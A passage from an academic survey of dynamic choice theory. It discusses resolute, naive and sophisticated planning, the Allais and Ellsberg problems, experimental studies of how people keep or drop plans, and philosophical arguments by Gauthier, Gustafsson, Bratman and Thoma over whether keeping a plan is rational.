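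His rule explains her refusal. Abigail had a 1/2 chance of winning the toss, and Benjamin would have got the treat if she had lost. If the mother gives it to Abigail now, the overall chances are 1/2 for each child. If she tosses again, they are 1/4 for Abigail and 3/4 for Benjamin. The mother prefers equal chances, so she gives Abigail the treat.

The philosopher John Broome would describe the outcomes differently. If the mother cares about fairness, then "Abigail gets the treat after winning a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat and Benjamin never had a chance". She can then value the fair outcome more highly while still maximizing expected utility and satisfying separability. Gustafsson defines a final outcome to include everything that matters to the agent, which leads to the same conclusion.

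This seems a good reply for the mother, because we can say what makes the second outcome worse. It helps the agent with the ticket much less, because no one treats her unfairly if she takes the million, and by assumption the money is worth the same to her however she gets it.

### Giving people chances

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, argue that chances can be valuable in themselves. They suggest that a 50% chance of a good is often worth more than half the value of the good. If so, it makes sense to spread chances between people, and someone can do so without being dynamically inconsistent.

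They test this with a harder case than the mother's. A decision maker can give a good to one person outright, or toss a coin between two others, in which case whoever receives it suffers a small loss. If a half-chance of the good is worth, say, 0.6 of the good itself, the two half-chances are worth 1.2 together, so tossing is better as long as the loss is small. But once the coin has landed, giving the good to the winner is slightly less efficient than giving it to the first person. A decision maker who considered only how much each person ends up with would then break her promise to the winner.

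Bradley and Stefánsson reply that she would then destroy the benefit she had given the two people, who had real chances only if she meant to act on the result. Someone who cares about chances therefore still has a reason to give the good to the winner, and can foresee this before she tosses the coin. Bradley and Stefánsson regard this as wise choice, Rabinowicz's combination of foresight and resolution.

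Whether she violates Machina's consequentialism depends on how we describe the outcomes. If we describe only who got what, she does, because her reason lies in the past. If we also include the chances each person had, she doesn't, but then we must describe the outcomes in the same detail when she makes a single choice at the start.

Bradley and Stefánsson think an agent with the Allais preferences should give up reduction, the requirement that she value a plan in a tree as she would value the same prospect in a single choice, rather than choose resolutely. They suggest that people have these preferences because they want to eliminate risk, or to avoid the regret of ending up with nothing when they could have had a sure million. An agent who has reached the choice node can achieve both by taking the million, whatever chance events came before. She should therefore plan from the start to take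 it, even if she would choose the riskier lottery when she had to decide before any chance event.

This is a serious challenge to Machina's rule. In our example, A was attractive because it was certain, and at the node the agent can have that certainty. If she wants to avoid the risk that remains, she has no reason to keep B. Machina's rule suits an agent who cares instead about her overall chances as they stood at the start. Gul's rule, applied to whole plans, can represent such an agent, but we can't infer which of the two concerns people have from the fact that they choose as Allais predicted.

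Bradley and Stefánsson also reject resoluteness in Ellsberg's problem, where an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Before the draw, a bet on red has a known one-in-three chance of winning. Suppose the agent can choose between red and black after learning that the drawn ball isn't yellow. Red's chance of winning could now be anywhere from one third to one, so a preference for known chances no longer gives her a reason to choose red. If she followed her earlier plan anyway, she would be ignoring how the information had changed the bet.

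### Cooperation between successive selves

Someone who wants to be resolute may find it hard to calculate the best plan. Analysts usually solve large trees by dynamic programming, a form of backward induction that keeps only the best continuation at each node. This relies on Bellman's principle that, at any node an optimal plan reaches, the rest of the plan is optimal for the problem that starts there. A resolute agent's best plan can violate this principle.

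*Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities* (Jaffray, 1999) considers an agent who knows no probabilities and ranks plans by the sum of their best and worst possible payoffs. Suppose that, depending on an event, she either receives 0 or chooses between a sure 4 and a gamble that pays 7 or 0. At the choice node, the sure payoff scores 8 and the gamble 7. At the start, however, the plan to take the gamble scores 7 and the plan to take the sure payoff only 4. If the other branch paid 10 instead of 0, the gamble plan would score 10 at the start and the sure-payoff plan 14. The analyst therefore can't decide which continuation to keep at the node without looking at the rest of the tree.

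She could compare all the plans at the start, but there may be too many. If chance can lead to any of 20 nodes, each with two options, there are over a million plans. Dynamic programming would need only 20 comparisons.

Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, looks for methods that are easier to compute and that a person could carry out. He interprets resolute choice as cooperation between the agent's successive selves, of which obedience to the first self is only one form. Each self judges the options by their future consequences, so its preferences are separable, but it may agree to act against those preferences for a common goal. The main goal is to avoid dominated plans, those for which some other feasible plan does at least as well whatever happens and better in some case.

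A self here is only the part of the agent's present mind that looks after her interests at a future node. Jaffray thinks this makes cooperation easier than between different people, because the selves can't bluff or hide their intentions from one another.

In the weakest form of cooperation, each self agrees only to avoid moves that belong only to dominated plans. The agent removes these moves and then chooses as a sophisticated agent would. This protects her from money pumps and from paying to avoid information. But she can still combine moves from different undominated plans into a dominated one when her later selves would refuse to carry out the better plan.

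For stronger cooperation, Jaffray returns to dynamic programming to generate candidate plans. The analyst assigns positive probabilities to the possible events and uses ordinary dynamic programming to find the plan with the highest expected gain. This plan is undominated. Repeating the calculation with other probabilities produces a short list of undominated plans. The probabilities need not represent the agent's beliefs, since they are used only to find candidates. The agent then chooses among these plans according to her actual preferences, working backwards from the end.

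Her later selves may accept only a limited loss. Jaffray therefore lets each self veto any listed plan that is worse for it, by more than a fixed amount, than the best continuation still available. The first self then picks the best remaining plan, and cooperation fails if none remains.

In the ticket example, keeping B for free dominates paying the fee, so the list contains only two plans, keeping B and swapping to A. At the later node, B is worth 0.083 less than A. If the later self is willing to accept that loss, the agent keeps B, a plan worth 0.55 to her at the start. If not, the later self vetoes B and she ends up with A, a plan worth only 0.50 to her at the start. A sophisticated agent pays the fee and gets 0.53. So if the later self won't accept the loss, our agent avoids a dominated plan but gets one that her first self likes even less.

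### Statistical rules and the data they produce

Statisticians also make plans of this kind when they choose a decision rule before seeing the data, since a rule specifies what to do for every possible set of results. Lim and Park (2026) argue in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* that a reasonable researcher may want to abandon some widely studied rules after seeing the results.

They concentrate on minimax regret. The regret of a rule is how much worse it does on average than the best rule someone could choose if she knew the truth. A minimax-regret rule minimizes the largest possible regret. Lim and Park consider such a rule for choosing between two treatments when a fair coin assigns each patient to one of them. For each treatment, we subtract half the number of patients who received it from its number of successes, then choose the treatment with the higher result.

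In an example they take from the econometrician Jörg Stoye, 550 of 1,000 patients recover on the old treatment and 99 of 100 on the new one. The number of recoveries exceeds half the number of patients by 50 for the old treatment and by 49 for the new one, so the rule selects the old treatment. But the recovery rates are 55% and 99%, and the standard error of the difference is only about two percentage points. Almost anyone who saw these results would choose the new treatment.

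Lim and Park ask what someone would have to believe to find the rule's choice sensible. A minimax-regret rule also maximizes expected payoff for some "least favourable" set of prior probabilities. They prove that in this problem every such prior gives probability 1 to the two recovery rates differing by one particular amount, about 2.3 percentage points. Updating on the data can't change this, even though the observed difference is 44 points.

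This example is extreme, because a fair coin would almost never divide 1,100 patients so unevenly. The researcher could choose the new treatment here without noticeably weakening the rule's guarantee. Lim and Park also find less extreme conflicts in real data, from an experiment that told some Saudi men how many other men supported women working outside the home. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 men who received the information signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 1 of the 16 who did not. A standard one-sided test favours providing the information (p = 0.041), but a researcher following the rule would withhold it. This is because most men in both groups did not sign their wives up, and the rule penalizes the larger group more for its failures. Lim and Park find 18 such subgroups at the 10% significance level, including 2 at the 5% level, among many overlapping subgroups.

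In another of their examples, a researcher has two studies of a policy. She knows that the effect in the first study is within 2 units of the effect in the population she cares about, and that the effect in the second is within 1 unit. The first study estimates an effect of 5 and the second an effect of −0.05, both with a standard error of 1. Even a cautious reading of the first study implies a benefit of about 1 unit. Under the minimax-regret rule, she uses only the second study and rejects the policy.

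Lim and Park argue from cases like these and do not measure how often researchers abandon their rules. They propose sophisticated rather than resolute choice. The researcher decides how she will judge her options after seeing each possible set of data, for example by their largest regret over a confidence interval. She then chooses a rule that does best on average by those later judgements, so she never wants to depart from it.

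A resolute researcher would stick to the minimax-regret rule and choose the old treatment in Stoye's example. This is harder to defend than keeping the coin toss. When our agent learns that her ticket is good, A still gives her a million and B an even chance of three million. But the researcher's data are evidence about how well the treatments work, and a plan that disregards so much of that evidence seems a poor one to stick to.

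## Which kind of chooser people turn out to be

Our agent prefers a sure million to a coin toss for three million, but reverses this preference when both depend on an earlier draw. Many people do the same, a pattern known as the common-ratio effect. Experimenters have used it to study what such people choose when they decide after the draw.

We can put the choice between A and B to an agent in three ways. In a planned choice, she decides before the first chance event and a machine carries out her decision. In a final choice, she decides after that event has turned out in her favour. In an isolated choice, there is no earlier event. Naive and sophisticated choosers both take B in the planned choice and A in the other two. A resolute chooser takes B in the planned and final choices, and A only in the isolated one. Choosing differently in the planned and final choices is therefore evidence against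 resoluteness, while choosing differently in the final and isolated choices is evidence for it.

### Choosing before and after the risk

In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) put the common-ratio choice into several sequential forms and paid participants real money. Each participant made only one choice, so no answer could influence another. The results violated timing independence, the condition that it should make no difference whether someone commits to an option before a chance event or picks it afterwards. Planned choices differed significantly from final ones, but final choices did not differ significantly from isolated ones. On average, then, people behaved like naive or sophisticated choosers. This counts against Machina's rule and the stage-by-stage agent, since both imply that planned and final choices agree.

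A study that records only one choice per person can't show whether anyone changes her mind. *Dynamic and Consequential Consistency of Choices Between Paths of Decision Trees* (Busemeyer, Weg and colleagues, 2000) therefore reports experiments that gave the same people all three kinds of choice. The 208 students earned about $8 on average for a 90-minute session. In the first experiments, a student faced four chance events, paying a cent each time to go on, and had about a 50% chance of getting through all four. If she did, she could take either 50 cents or a fair gamble between $1.20 and a batch of tedious arithmetic problems. A later experiment raised the sure payment to between $7 and $11 and replaced the arithmetic with a smaller payment. The table gives the share of choices that went to the gamble.

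| Students | Planned | Final | Isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue | 62% | 67% | 66% |
| Indiana | 56% | 48% | 43% |
| Indiana, larger payments | 61% | 50% | 44% |

Like our agent, the Indiana students moved from planning to gamble towards taking the sure thing, while the Purdue students moved slightly the other way.

People also sometimes answer the same question differently when asked twice, so Busemeyer and colleagues measured how often students did this. The baseline was roughly a quarter to a third of cases. Planned and final choices disagreed about 8 percentage points more often than this baseline, a significant difference. Final and isolated choices disagreed about 1 point more often than the baseline, which was not significant.

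These comparisons matched choices from separate trials. In three of the five experiments, students were not asked for a plan in the trials where they made a final choice. They may not have had one, and McClennen's agent, unlike Machina's, can be resolute only if he has a plan. The other two experiments are closer to what McClennen had in mind, and they also allow a comparison within a single trial. Students stated a plan, worked through the chance events and then chose again, and the computer picked one of the two answers at random to determine their payment. Purdue students departed from their plans 23% of the time. When they were asked for the same plan twice, their answers differed 22% of the time. For Indiana students the figures were 27% and 19%, but the 27% is based on only 56 observations.

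So most people did what they had just said they would do. We can't tell how many were resolute, because some presumably wanted the same thing both times and, as Busemeyer and colleagues point out, a recent answer is easy to remember and repeat. They think people changed their minds because possible losses matter more to people as the moment of commitment approaches, an explanation that doesn't involve attitudes to probability. That would make the student more like Strotz's impatient consumer than like our agent, whose tastes stay fixed.

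Reduction may fail too. *When Allais meets Ulysses* reports another experiment in which the same people faced several versions of the common-ratio choice. It found that violations of reduction depend heavily on how large the probabilities are, so some people may be closer to the stage-by-stage agent in some trees than in others.

### Sorting people into types

To separate naive choosers from sophisticated ones, the tree needs an earlier choice whose value depends on what the agent expects to do later. A gap between planned and final choices isn't enough. Hey and Lotito (2007) built such a tree in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*. With probability 1/4, the subject reaches a choice between £30 for sure and an 80% chance of £50. Otherwise she gets nothing. At the start, she can instead take a gamble that pays £31 with probability 1/4 and £1 otherwise. This pays £1 more, whatever happens,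 than going on and taking the £30.

Suppose she prefers £30 to the gamble, but prefers a 20% chance of £50 to the settlement. A sophisticated chooser settles, because she knows she would take the £30. A naive chooser goes on, intending to gamble, and then takes the £30, so she ends up £1 worse off than if she had settled. A resolute chooser goes on and gambles.

Fifty students at the University of York faced twelve trees, in three sets of four. They also bid for each tree in groups of five, after 15 minutes per set to practise and think. At the end one subject in each group drew a numbered ball to pick a tree, and the group's highest bidder paid the second-highest bid and received what she had won in that tree. Everyone got a £20 fee. Bids are useful because, as in Siniscalchi's account, naive and sophisticated choosers can value the same tree differently. (The researchers also rigged the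 chance events so that subjects would reach the later choices, which they admit was a deception.)

Hey and Lotito inferred each subject's type from all 24 of her choices and bids, because people in such experiments typically change 25–35% of their answers to repeated questions, which makes a few choices unreliable evidence. They assumed that each subject had rank-dependent preferences and made random errors, then chose the type that made her responses most likely. They classified half the subjects as naive, 40% as resolute and 10% as sophisticated.

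The number of resolute subjects surprised the researchers, and there are reasons to doubt it. They never asked subjects to choose between the £30 and the gamble without the earlier risk, so in any one set of trees a resolute subject makes the same choices as an expected-utility maximizer who likes the gamble. The researchers can distinguish the two only by the bids and the assumed form of the subject's preferences. Incentives were also weak, because a choice affected a subject's pay only if the draw picked that tree and she had won the auction, about one chance in sixty on average. Some classifications are also nearly ties. One subject is classified as naive with a probability of 34% by the researchers' own formula, compared with 33% for each of the other two types.

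Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, tried a simpler design with 71 subjects in Rome. Each subject divided €40 between Left and Right. A chance event then picked a side, and she divided the money she had put there between two further options. A second chance event determined which of the two paid out. She did this for 27 problems with different probabilities and received her winnings from one of them, drawn at random.

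The two divisions give different information. The next table shows what a hypothetical subject would do if Left had a 60% chance at the first stage and then an 80% chance at the second. She is moderately risk-averse and overweights small chances of winning.

| Type | Put on Left at first | Then put on Left again | Share at second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | €20.00 | €13.80 | 69% |
| Sophisticated | €24.69 | €17.04 | 69% |
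| Naive | €28.88 | €19.93 | 69% |
| Resolute | €28.88 | €23.32 | 81% |

The naive and resolute choosers make the same choice at the first stage because they have the same plan. At the second stage, every chooser except the resolute one divides the money as if the problem had started there.

Hey and Panaccione again fitted each type to each subject's decisions. The next table compares their results with the earlier ones.

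| Subjects | Myopic | Naive | Resolute | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| York, all 50 | – | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| York, 28 who clearly depart from expected utility | – | 15 | 12 | 1 |
| Rome, all 71 | 7 | 9 | 39 | 16 |
| Rome, 35 who clearly depart from expected utility | 2 | 2 | 24 | 7 |
| Rome, 24 of those 35 whom one type fits significantly best | 2 | 0 | 18 | 4 |

Many people in both experiments were resolute, and only a minority were the sophisticated choosers that economists usually assume. Naive choosers made up half the York sample but an eighth of the Rome one. Resolute behaviour was more common in Rome, where the software required only 45 seconds' thought before the first decision and 15 before the second. Practice therefore can't fully explain it, though Hey and Lotito had suggested that 15 minutes of practice encouraged their subjects to work out a strategy and keep to it.

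The Rome method also recovers types fairly well in simulations. Among 100 simulated subjects of each type, it misclassified no naive or resolute subjects, 3 sophisticated ones and 30 myopic ones, 12 of whom it classified as resolute. But a real subject might not belong to any of the four types. Someone who used one rule of thumb for the first division and another for the second could look resolute without having made a plan. Presenting the second stage on its own as well would have helped to rule this out.

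### What could refute each model

Expected-utility maximizers are the main obstacle to counting how many people are naive, resolute or sophisticated, because all three types behave identically if they maximize expected utility. Any type we assign to such a person reflects only random errors in her choices. In Rome, the choices of 36 of the 71 subjects did not differ significantly from expected utility, and for 35 no type fitted significantly better than the rest. *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, by Caferra, Hey and colleagues, puts expected-utility maximizers in a separate category.

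Researchers also can't easily observe a plan. If they ask subjects for one and don't enforce it, the subjects have no reason to answer honestly, and the question may prompt them to plan when they otherwise wouldn't. If the researchers enforce the plan, the subjects no longer have a later choice to make. As a compromise, Busemeyer and colleagues drew at random whether to carry out the plan or the final choice. This gave subjects a reason to take both seriously, but it also made the plan binding half the time.

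In *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023) ask what we can learn from actual choices alone. They assume that an agent has one fixed ranking of outcomes at her first choice and another, possibly different, at her second. We can adapt their examples to two restaurants, North and South, that both serve fish and pasta every day. Only North serves curry on Monday, and only South serves it on Tuesday.

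A diner who goes to South on Monday and North on Tuesday, and eats fish both times, can't be naive. The meal she planned to eat at South on Monday was also available there on Tuesday, and the meal she planned to eat at North on Tuesday was also available there on Monday, so a naive diner would have had to prefer the first meal on Monday and the second on Tuesday. A sophisticated diner could easily behave this way, because she might know that she would order the curry if she saw it and want to avoid doing so.

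Suppose she goes to North on Monday and has fish, then goes to South on Tuesday and has pasta. Each time she chooses the restaurant with curry and orders something else. These choices refute sophistication. On Monday she chose fish at North from the full menu, so she should expect to choose fish there on Tuesday too, and by the same reasoning she should expect to have pasta at South on Monday. Her choice of restaurant is then a choice of fish over pasta on Monday and pasta over fish on Tuesday, although she could have had either on both days. A naive diner might make the same choices by planning to have curry each time and changing her mind at the table.

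Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that if the agent never makes the same first choice twice, only contradictions of these two kinds, extended to longer series of choices, can refute the two models. If she repeats a first choice, the naive model also requires her second choices to be consistent with each other. A diner who picks fish over pasta at North one day and pasta over fish there the next is therefore not naive in their sense either.

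They do not test a resolute model. A resolute diner chooses the best combination of restaurant and dish by her first ranking and sticks to it. The diner in both stories does not fit this model, since she chooses one combination over another on Monday and reverses the choice on Tuesday. But if a diner's choices do fit the model, they look exactly like those of someone whose two rankings are the same. To show that she is resolute, we also need to know her isolated choice, which is what she would order if she found herself at the restaurant without having planned to go there.

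A model can fit data well without having passed a demanding test. In 2021, Blow, Browning and Crawford proposed a test for sophisticated consumers who give extra weight to the present. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that the test accepts some data that no such consumer could produce, and that at certain prices it accepts any pattern of spending.

Another approach is to observe what people will do to restrict their later options. Le Yaouanq (2015), in *Anticipating preference reversals*, compares people's choices between menus with their later choices from those menus. A sophisticated person picks the restrictions that help her, and a naive one overlooks some of them. This distinguishes those two well, but it can't distinguish a resolute person from someone who never changes her mind, because neither has any use for restrictions.

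The past can affect a later choice for reasons other than commitment to a plan. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2005) note in *Are bygones bygones?* that emotions can influence how much risk people take. Someone who gambles after surviving an earlier risk may be keeping to a plan, or she may feel lucky. If the probabilities are unknown, her beliefs matter too. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* rejects Bayesian updating for more than half its subjects, so some people may depart from a plan because of how they revised their beliefs.

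### Whether people can be resolute

The Rome results are the best evidence here that some people can carry out a plan they would not choose afresh. They involved only €40 and a delay of about a minute, whereas Hammond's drug user would have to overcome an addiction. Still, they bear on Rabinowicz's defence of paying a fee to fix B, because that defence isn't available to someone who can rely on herself to keep B for free.

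The number of people who choose resolutely has no direct bearing on whether doing so is rational. Half the York students were classed as naive, but few people would take this as a reason to approve of naive choice.

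## Whether it is rational to keep a plan one would now drop

Suppose our agent planned to keep B, and her ticket turns out to be good. She now holds a coin toss for $3M and can swap it for A, a sure million. If she had never made a plan she would swap, because A is worth 1 to her and B only 0.917. There is a simple argument that she should swap anyway:

1. Her preferences take account of everything she cares about.
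2. She prefers A to B.
3. She is able to take A.
4. If she can have an option she prefers, all things considered, it is irrational for her to choose another.

It follows that keeping B is irrational. Gustafsson argues in this way against resolute choice, and cites the philosopher Katie Steele for the claim that preferences should already include everything the agent cares about. (He makes a possible exception to the last premise where there are infinitely many options, each worse than some other.)

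The argument also matters before the agent reaches the node. David Gauthier (1994) points out in *Assure and Threaten* that someone who believes she is rational can't sincerely intend to do something she thinks would be irrational. So if the agent accepts the argument, she can't even adopt the plan to keep B.

Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of what happens when a resolute agent adopts a plan. Each implies a different reply.

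| Approach | What happens at the node | Reply to the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | She keeps B although she prefers A | It can be rational to choose against a preference |
| Revision | She has come to prefer B | She doesn't prefer A |
| Constraint | She can no longer swap | She isn't able to take A |
| Second-order | She prefers A, but a preference for steadfastness moves her to keep B | Her preference for A leaves something out |
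| Fine-grained | She cares whether she has kept to her plan | The options are no longer simply A and B |
| Conservative | She keeps to her plan unless she prefers not to | None, so she may swap |

### Choosing against a preference

Gustafsson attributes the counter-preferential approach to Gauthier and Buchak. Gauthier's defence of it starts with an example adapted from Hume, in which two farmers' crops ripen a week apart. Both do better if they harvest together than if each works alone. But the first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once his neighbour has helped him, he gains nothing by returning the help. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, so each harvests alone. The first farmer could get the help by sincerely assuring his neighbour that he will return it, but he can't be sincere if he thinks that returning it would be irrational.

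Gauthier concludes that the farmer has misunderstood his reasons. He argues that we should judge a way of deliberating by how well an agent's life goes if she uses it, counting the opportunities it opens up as well as the acts it recommends. An act is rational if the best way of deliberating supports it, even if some other act would have better results at the time. So an agent should keep a commitment if she expects to do better by making and keeping it than she would have done without it.

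He applies this to a puzzle of Gregory Kavka's. A wealthy scholar will put a million dollars in your bank account at midnight if he believes then that you intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin will make you miserable for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at reading intentions, and he doesn't care whether you drink it. By eight you either have the money or you don't, so drinking seems pointless. But if you know tonight that you will think so tomorrow, you can't form the intention.

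Gauthier says you should drink, and thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". If there were no better way to get the money, you would presumably agree to spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube in your mouth to deliver the toxin at eight. Deciding to drink it gets you the same million without the bad night.

The fee in our example serves the same purpose as the couch. Our agent can pay 0.02 to guarantee B, or she can resolve to keep B and save the fee. She has to convince herself that she will keep B, since she will decline to pay only if she expects to keep it. By the time she could swap, she has already saved the fee, just as you already have the million by eight o'clock.

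When she can pay to fix B, keeping B passes Gauthier's test, because without a plan she would have paid and would now hold B minus the fee. In the original tree, where she can't pay to fix B, the result is less clear. The plan to keep B is better at the start, but if she ever has to act on it, she will give up a million she would otherwise have taken. Gauthier says that a rational agent can't commit herself to an act if she believes that doing it would leave her worse off than making no commitment. Whether she passes depends on whether we apply this to her plan as a whole or to the occasion when she has to act on it. Threats raise a similar problem, because someone who makes a threat has to carry it out only if it fails, and Gauthier admits that his account may not seem to fit them.

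### Whether the comparison with having no plan still matters

Gauthier and McClennen both compare keeping the plan with never having adopted it. Gustafsson, following Michael Bratman in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, replies that this comparison matters only while the agent is deciding whether to adopt the plan. Once she has a good ticket, she can't choose to have had no plan, but she can choose A, which she prefers to B. She can agree with Gauthier that she would otherwise be holding B minus the fee, be glad that she made the plan, and still swap.

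Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, describes what Bratman calls the standard view, on which whether an act is rational depends on how well it serves the agent's ends at the time, so far as she can still achieve them. Gauthier's main complaint is that deliberating this way defeats its own purpose. An agent who does so pays for B, or misses the scholar's million, although she could have done better by her own standards. He claims only that we should prefer an account on which being rational doesn't get in the agent's way, not that the standard view is inconsistent.

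But Gauthier concedes that no account can avoid this problem completely, because agents deliberate from different points in time. If every account sometimes has this defect, the defect alone isn't enough to refute the standard view.

It also seems possible to have a good reason to acquire a disposition but no good reason to act on it. Derek Parfit gives convincing examples of this, according to *Practical Rationality and Preference*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of essays on Gauthier's work. For instance, suppose someone offers you a million dollars to take a pill that will dispose you to break your own finger tomorrow. It may be sensible to take the pill, but it doesn't follow that you should break the finger. Gauthier could answer that a pill bypasses deliberation, whereas someone who drinks the toxin has reasoned her way to it. But in the morning she has little reason to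 drink it except that she formed the intention the night before.

Thoma argues that Gauthier's defence fails on its own terms when an agent's preferences shift. She imagines planning to watch one episode of a TV show in a coffee break, then preferring to watch another when it ends. Gauthier judges ways of deliberating by how well they serve the agent's aims, and the way that serves her aims best at that moment allows a second episode. This is true even if she still wants to stop after one episode tomorrow, because a policy of stopping every day except today would suit her better than a policy of stopping every day.

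Our agent is in a stronger position in one respect, because her preferences haven't shifted. Even at the node, she agrees that the plan to keep B was the best one to make. But the point about exceptions applies to her too. If she will hold a similar ticket every year, she can want to keep B in every future year and still want to swap this time, when she already knows the ticket is good.

McClennen's idea that successive selves cooperate faces a related difficulty. Thoma imagines that the first farmer returns from a break to find that his neighbour has harvested the rest of his field without asking. Returning the favour might be nice, but if he doesn't care about being nice, it isn't irrational to do nothing. A later self who has to honour a plan she had no say in seems to be in the same position. If we instead treat the two selves as one person, she did make the plan, but her new preferences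 normally replace her old ones. It would be bizarre for the farmer to insist on helping a neighbour who would now rather work alone.

The agent avoids both objections, since she made the plan herself and still thinks it was the best one. But it is hard to see who benefits if she keeps B now, because her earlier self wanted the better of two prospects and the first chance event is already over. Thoma mentions, though, that on some views, satisfying the preferences people had can benefit them even when they are no longer around.

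### Not reopening the question

People often carry out plans without reconsidering them. Bratman thinks this can be rational, because people have limited time and attention and need to coordinate what they do. He assesses an agent's habits of reconsidering her plans by how well they serve her in the long run. If her habits are good, she can be rational in carrying out a plan without reconsidering it, even when reconsidering would have led her to drop it.

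He limits this defence to avoid a version of J. J. C. Smart's objection to rule utilitarianism. Smart asked why anyone should obey a generally useful rule after seeing that breaking it would do more good this time, and called such obedience "rule-worship".

A habit of this kind could lead our agent to keep B. Everything has gone as she foresaw, and it may be sensible not to reconsider a plan when that happens. But if the organizers ask whether she would like to swap, and she stops to compare A with B, the habit no longer keeps her from switching. Thoma notes that Bratman doesn't apply his account to temptation, although the philosopher Richard Holton does.

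Hinchman (2017), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, finds both views unsatisfactory. He asks how forming an intention could make it rational for an agent to follow through if she would abandon the intention on reconsidering, since her perspective when she acts seems to be the one that counts. He answers that someone who commits herself to a course of action expects her later self to be swept along by her understanding of her life as a story. This may explain how people keep their plans without a struggle, but it is less clear that it gives our agent a reason to keep B once she is no longer swept along.

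Bratman (2016) also raises the worry that sticking to a plan is a kind of bad faith. He thinks the practical reasons to be someone who plans are only part of the answer.

### Changing the preference or removing the option

On the revision approach, which Gustafsson finds in McClennen's early work, the agent comes to prefer B when she adopts the plan. The argument for swapping then no longer applies to her, but only because she no longer has a plan she would rather drop.

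Gustafsson objects that adopting a plan in this way would be an extra option in the decision tree. Our agent could decline the fee and either keep her preferences or change them. If changing them lowered the utility of every outcome by more than 0.02, she would do better to pay the fee.

He adds that if an agent has to give up a preference to avoid a bad result, this counts against the preference. The best reply is that she needn't give up much. Like an agent who follows Machina's rule, she can still prefer A when offered the two afresh, and prefer B only after running the earlier risk. But most people probably could not acquire such preferences just by making a plan.

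The constraint approach removes the option of swapping. Gustafsson cites Strotz and Hammond for it, both of whom discuss people who bind themselves in advance. But deciding not to swap doesn't make an agent unable to swap. For Odysseus, sailing past the Sirens tied to the mast and sailing past them free to move were different options. If our agent has lost the ability to swap, she has nothing to decide at the node, and we should have included the means of losing that ability in her original tree. Gauthier also denies that being rational limits what a person can do. He says an act is possible for her if she would or might do it given sufficient reason.

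### Caring about keeping the plan

The second-order approach does not change the agent's preference for A, but adds a preference for being steadfast, which moves her to keep B. Following Steele, Gustafsson replies that if the agent cares about being steadfast, this should already count in her overall preference between keeping B and taking A. If she then prefers on balance to keep B, a second level of preferences is unnecessary.

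He attributes the approach to a 1997 article by McClennen. But the philosopher Adrian Piper, in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, cites what seems to be the same page for McClennen's dismissal of a similar idea, that a resolute person might simply value consistency with her earlier choices. Piper agrees with McClennen, because whether someone has such a preference depends on accidents of personality.

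Piper thinks we have a reason to keep our resolutions because acting on them keeps the self unified and coherent over time. In her example, a woman resolves to drive a sick friend to the hospital and later finds that paying a limousine service would cost her less overall. Piper thinks the woman still has a reason to drive him herself. This reason seems to apply less to our agent. If she swaps, she acts on a preference for A over B that she has had all along, so it isn't obvious that she becomes less coherent.

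On the fine-grained approach, whether an agent keeps her plan is part of the outcome. Gustafsson cites Machina and a later paper by McClennen as examples. Our agent chooses between keeping B as planned and taking a million after dropping her plan. She keeps B if dropping the plan makes the million worse for her by more than 0.083. The plan is still worth 0.55 because she never drops it.

Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about sticking to a plan for its own sake. He cites Broome's claim that deciding on a plan does not by itself give anyone a reason to stick to it. Otherwise an agent could create a reason to do almost anything by planning to do it. Suppose our agent loses 0.09 in value whenever she drops a plan. If she had carelessly planned to take a sure prize worth 0.95 when she could have had A, she would now have to take the smaller prize.

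Gustafsson recognizes that this places a substantive limit on what people may rationally prefer, which a purely formal decision theory would not. The limit may be too strict, since many people take pride in finishing what they start and it seems harsh to call them irrational. But pride would be as much a reason to keep a bad plan as a good one, so it doesn't explain why our agent should keep this one.

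He also argues from the case of an agent with circular preferences who plans to keep one option and refuse a second that she can have later. When she made the plan, she already preferred to end up choosing the second option, and she still prefers it when the time comes. So apart from the plan, she has never had a reason to refuse it.

This argument doesn't apply to our agent. Because she preferred BpC to ApC at the start, she had a reason to keep B that didn't depend on having adopted a plan. Her opponents need to show that this reason disappeared when she learned that the ticket was good.

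### Whether she is honouring a sunk cost

Someone who sits through a bad film because she has paid for her seat is honouring a sunk cost, one she can no longer recover. Gustafsson argues that an agent makes a similar mistake if she refuses a trade only because accepting it would mean she had been money-pumped. The agent may have missed a chance to keep something for free, but that chance is gone whether she trades or not. Robert Nozick objected to ignoring sunk costs, but Gustafsson thinks a later critic rebutted him.

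The charge of honouring sunk costs doesn't fit our agent well, because she has paid nothing and isn't trying to recoup the risk she took. A resolute film-goer wouldn't stay through a bad film, either. If she had planned for that possibility in advance, she would have planned to leave, since staying would only make the outcome worse. So resolute choice does not generally lead people to honour sunk costs.

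A broader version of the sunk-cost charge does apply. It says that the past should affect a choice only by changing what the agent can still get, so the risk our agent has survived should not count in favour of B. But this principle is separability, which she rejects, so calling the risk a sunk cost gives her no new reason to ignore it.

### Whether the argument assumes separability

The argument for swapping may have the same weakness. It relies on the claim that our agent prefers A to B, which can mean two things. It can mean that she would choose A if offered the two with no history behind them. This is true by stipulation, but to infer that she should take A at the node, we have to assume separability, which means that the history makes no difference. Or it can mean that she prefers A at the node, all things considered. The argument then doesn't need separability, but Machina's agent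 can deny the claim, since she prefers B there.

Describing the final outcomes more fully doesn't settle the matter, because the agent cares about how her chances are spread across the outcomes, and this spread isn't a feature of any one of them. Her preference for BpC over ApC reflects what she cares about as much as her preference for A over B does. To show that she should act on her preference for A over B, her opponents need a reason to think that A and B are the relevant prospects.

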